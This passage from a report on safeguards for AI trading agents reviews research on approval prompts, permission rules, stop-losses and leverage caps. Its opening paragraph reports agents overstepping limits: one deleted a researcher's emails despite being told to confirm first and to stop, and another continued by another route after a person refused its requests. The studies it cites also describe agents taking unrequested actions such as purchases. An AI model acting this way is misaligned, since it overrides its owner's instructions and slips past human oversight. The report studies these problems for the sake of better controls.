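An agent may also ignore the interruption. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued by another route. A refusal applies only to one request, so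 ruling out other routes to the same result requires a hard limit.

### Rules that still say "ask"

Setting rules in advance should avoid many of these problems, but Yan found that people often write rules that don't settle any decisions. In an online experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

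Users in one group approved each action themselves. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. Users in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, including spending money.

| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
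| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower with the rules than when people were asked to approve every action (95 per cent interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rules and the model's referrals was less certain. People in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people who were asked about every action.

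Fatigue does not explain this result, because the group with the most prompts was also the strictest. People who had already written a rule may have assumed that a request reaching them had passed some sort of check. Yan's study cannot show whether they did, and it is weakened by Yan's decision to recruit extra people for the rules group alone after the initial random assignment.

The few firm rules worked as intended, with "never" rules blocking all 31 unrequested actions they covered and "allow" rules letting through all 15. For a trading agent, "ask me before large trades" would therefore be a weak rule, while "no order above $500" would settle in advance which orders are blocked. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so an owner's confidence is little evidence that the controls work.

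Brokers could help by setting firm limits as the default. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on robo-advisers, services that choose and manage a portfolio automatically. In that research, investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the platform's default of 50 per cent in shares, and first-time users were the least likely to change it. A default loss limit would probably protect many customers who would never set one themselves.

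### Advice that takes one click to follow

Requiring a person's approval can block good advice as well as bad. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that an Indian broker introduced in 2015. It used three years of prices to calculate how customers could spread their money across shares to get the best return for the risk, and it let them place all the necessary trades with one click. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that human advisers sometimes fail to diversify their clients' portfolios because clients hesitate over each of the many trades this requires.

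The main analysis compares customers' behaviour in the month before and the month after they first used the tool. The number of customers varies by outcome, from about 1,200 to 7,500.

Customers who had held shares in only one or two companies gained the most. They roughly doubled the number of companies they held, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Customers who already held shares in more than ten companies traded more and paid higher fees, but their returns did not improve. Across all users, monthly fees rose by about 15 per cent. An agent that makes trading effortless could also lead an owner who already has a sensible portfolio to trade more and pay higher fees without earning better returns.

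Users also became less prone to the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and hold those that have lost. Before they used the tool, the share of gains they sold exceeded the share of losses they sold by about 2 percentage points. The gap narrowed by 0.6 points, or about 30 per cent. Part of the change may reflect the trades the tool recommended rather than a shift in how users thought.

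People may start using a tool like this just when they already plan to trade more. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues used a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who gets a treatment. On certain days the broker's advisers phoned customers to promote the tool. The researchers compared customers who answered and used it during the call with those who missed the call. The disposition effect again fell, and returns over a month improved by 3.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The increase in fees was larger but less certain, and volatility no longer fell.

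The comparison is useful but imperfect. Missing a call may be close to chance, but the customers who used the tool had chosen to, and they had also just spoken to an adviser. A month is also a short time to judge returns. No group's trades went through without a click, so the study shows the effect of making advice easy to follow, not of giving up the decision.

### A reminder to sell and an automatic sale

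*The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2016) came closer to comparing advice with automatic execution. In its laboratory experiment, 72 people in Germany traded six simulated assets. Each asset's price rose by 6 per cent or fell by 5 per cent in every round, with a fixed chance of rising that participants did not know.

One group traded without limits. A second group set a lower and an upper price for each asset, and the software sold the asset when its price reached either limit. A third group also set both prices but only received a reminder when one was reached, and decided for themselves whether to sell.

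Automatic selling significantly reduced the disposition effect because people sold more of their losing assets. The reminder made no significant difference, although it came at the right moment and repeated the participants' own plan. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that people benefit from committing to a sale before a loss occurs, because they become reluctant to sell afterward.

Selling losers was often sensible in this experiment. The worst asset had a 40 per cent chance of rising and lost an average of 0.6 per cent a round, so a falling price was a sign of a bad one. Kaminski and Lo showed that a stop-loss does not raise the average return if past prices carry no such information. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people carry out an automatic plan than that the plan will make money.

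In *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026) found that ordinary investors were more likely to set their selling price at or above what they had paid when a position was losing money. Such an order commits them to waiting for a recovery. An owner should therefore choose an agent's loss limit before it trades, and not revise it in the middle of a loss.

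### Capping leverage

The best evidence on a compulsory limit comes from American currency traders. In October 2010 the CFTC capped the leverage that brokers could offer retail customers at 50 times for major currency pairs and 20 times for others. European traders could still use more. Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, treated the cap as a natural experiment and compared American and European traders before and after it, using trading records from nearly 50 brokers.

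The cap reduced trading volume by 23 per cent. Monthly returns for the fifth of traders who used the most leverage improved by 18 percentage points relative to those who used the least. The high-leverage traders had been losing an average of 44 per cent a month, so the cap removed about 40 per cent of their losses. It had no significant effect on traders who used little leverage, and brokers did not charge wider spreads.

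Most of the benefit seems to have come from lower trading costs, because the traders' forecasts did not noticeably improve. They still lost money quickly. A $10,000 account that loses 44 per cent a month holds about $310 after six months, and one that loses 26 per cent a month holds about $1,640. An owner who wants to keep most of the money needs a much lower cap, a cumulative loss limit, or both.

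The CFTC announced in January 2010 that it wanted to restrict leverage to protect traders. The announcement attracted attention but did not significantly change trading volume, leverage or returns. This result is consistent with the failure of the reminder in the laboratory, although it was not a test of a well-designed risk warning.

European limits went further in August 2018. They covered contracts for difference, which pay customers the change in price of an asset they do not own. Maximum leverage ranged from 30 times for major currency pairs to 2 times for cryptocurrencies. Brokers also had to close positions when the money behind them fell to half the required margin, and could not pursue customers for more than their accounts held.

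Under a single leverage cap, a trader who has to halve their leverage can restore the original risk by switching to an asset that is twice as volatile. Setting lower caps for more volatile assets addresses this. Pelster (2024) uses individual investors' trading records to study how they react to leverage constraints of this kind. The European measures started together, which makes it harder to attribute any change in losses to the leverage cap alone.

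### Willingness to delegate

In laboratory experiments, many people are willing to let an algorithm invest for them. In a German experiment with 114 students, investors chose ten times between an algorithm and a human fund manager, who was the member of their group with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. When fees were equal, 56 per cent chose the algorithm at first, 44 per cent midway through and 63 per cent at the end. When fees differed, more than 80 per cent chose the cheaper option.

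The students did not abandon the algorithm more quickly than the human after a mistake, but they judged both by results, especially recent ones, and gave little weight to whether a decision had been sensible when it was made. An owner who judges a trading agent this way may increase its budget after a lucky month.

People may be less willing to delegate when the alternative is deciding for themselves, because they tend to overrate their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could either decide for themselves or delegate to a robo-adviser that always made the decision with the highest expected payment.

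People are far more likely to choose an algorithm in a hypothetical task than to use one in practice. In a representative German survey by the team that ran the student experiment, only about 30 per cent of people were familiar with financial algorithms or robo-advisers, yet about half chose the algorithm in a hypothetical investment task. Of the Indian broker's customers who made at least one trade, about 4 per cent tried the free tool, and the median user tried it once. Less than two months after Robinhood launched its agent accounts, the share using them was at most 0.25 per cent.

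Usage records offer some evidence of fuller delegation. Anthropic's sample included a group of actions in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit on their own. The group scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest scores in the sample, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

### From human traders to software

The findings on leverage should carry over fairly well to AI agents, because they depend mainly on arithmetic. A smaller position costs less to trade and can withstand a larger fall in price, whether a person or an agent chose it. DXAP's agents, like the American currency traders, lost most heavily on highly leveraged positions. Limiting leverage may not help agents by the same amount, because they might trade more often instead.

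Stop-losses are a less direct match. They help people partly because people are reluctant to sell at a loss, and a program that follows a fixed rule has no such reluctance. A language model might still imitate it because it learned from text written by people. The owner can also be reluctant, and has to approve each sale at a loss if the agent needs approval for every trade. Requiring approval only for orders that increase risk would avoid this. Coinbase similarly exempts closing orders from its spending caps.

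Warnings have had little effect on people or AI agents. Fischbacher's participants ignored reminders of their own plans, and DXRG's agents calculated how close they were to liquidation but did not choose smaller positions. The reasons may be quite different, but a limit enforced by the broker works in both cases.

Most of the evidence on how people approve the actions of software they supervise comes from programming. The size of a trade may be easier to judge than a computer command, since it is a single number. It is much harder to judge whether the trade is a good one, and an owner who could do so reliably would have less need for the agent. Approval is therefore likely to be most useful for rare decisions that the owner understands, such as adding money, allowing leverage or raising a loss limit.
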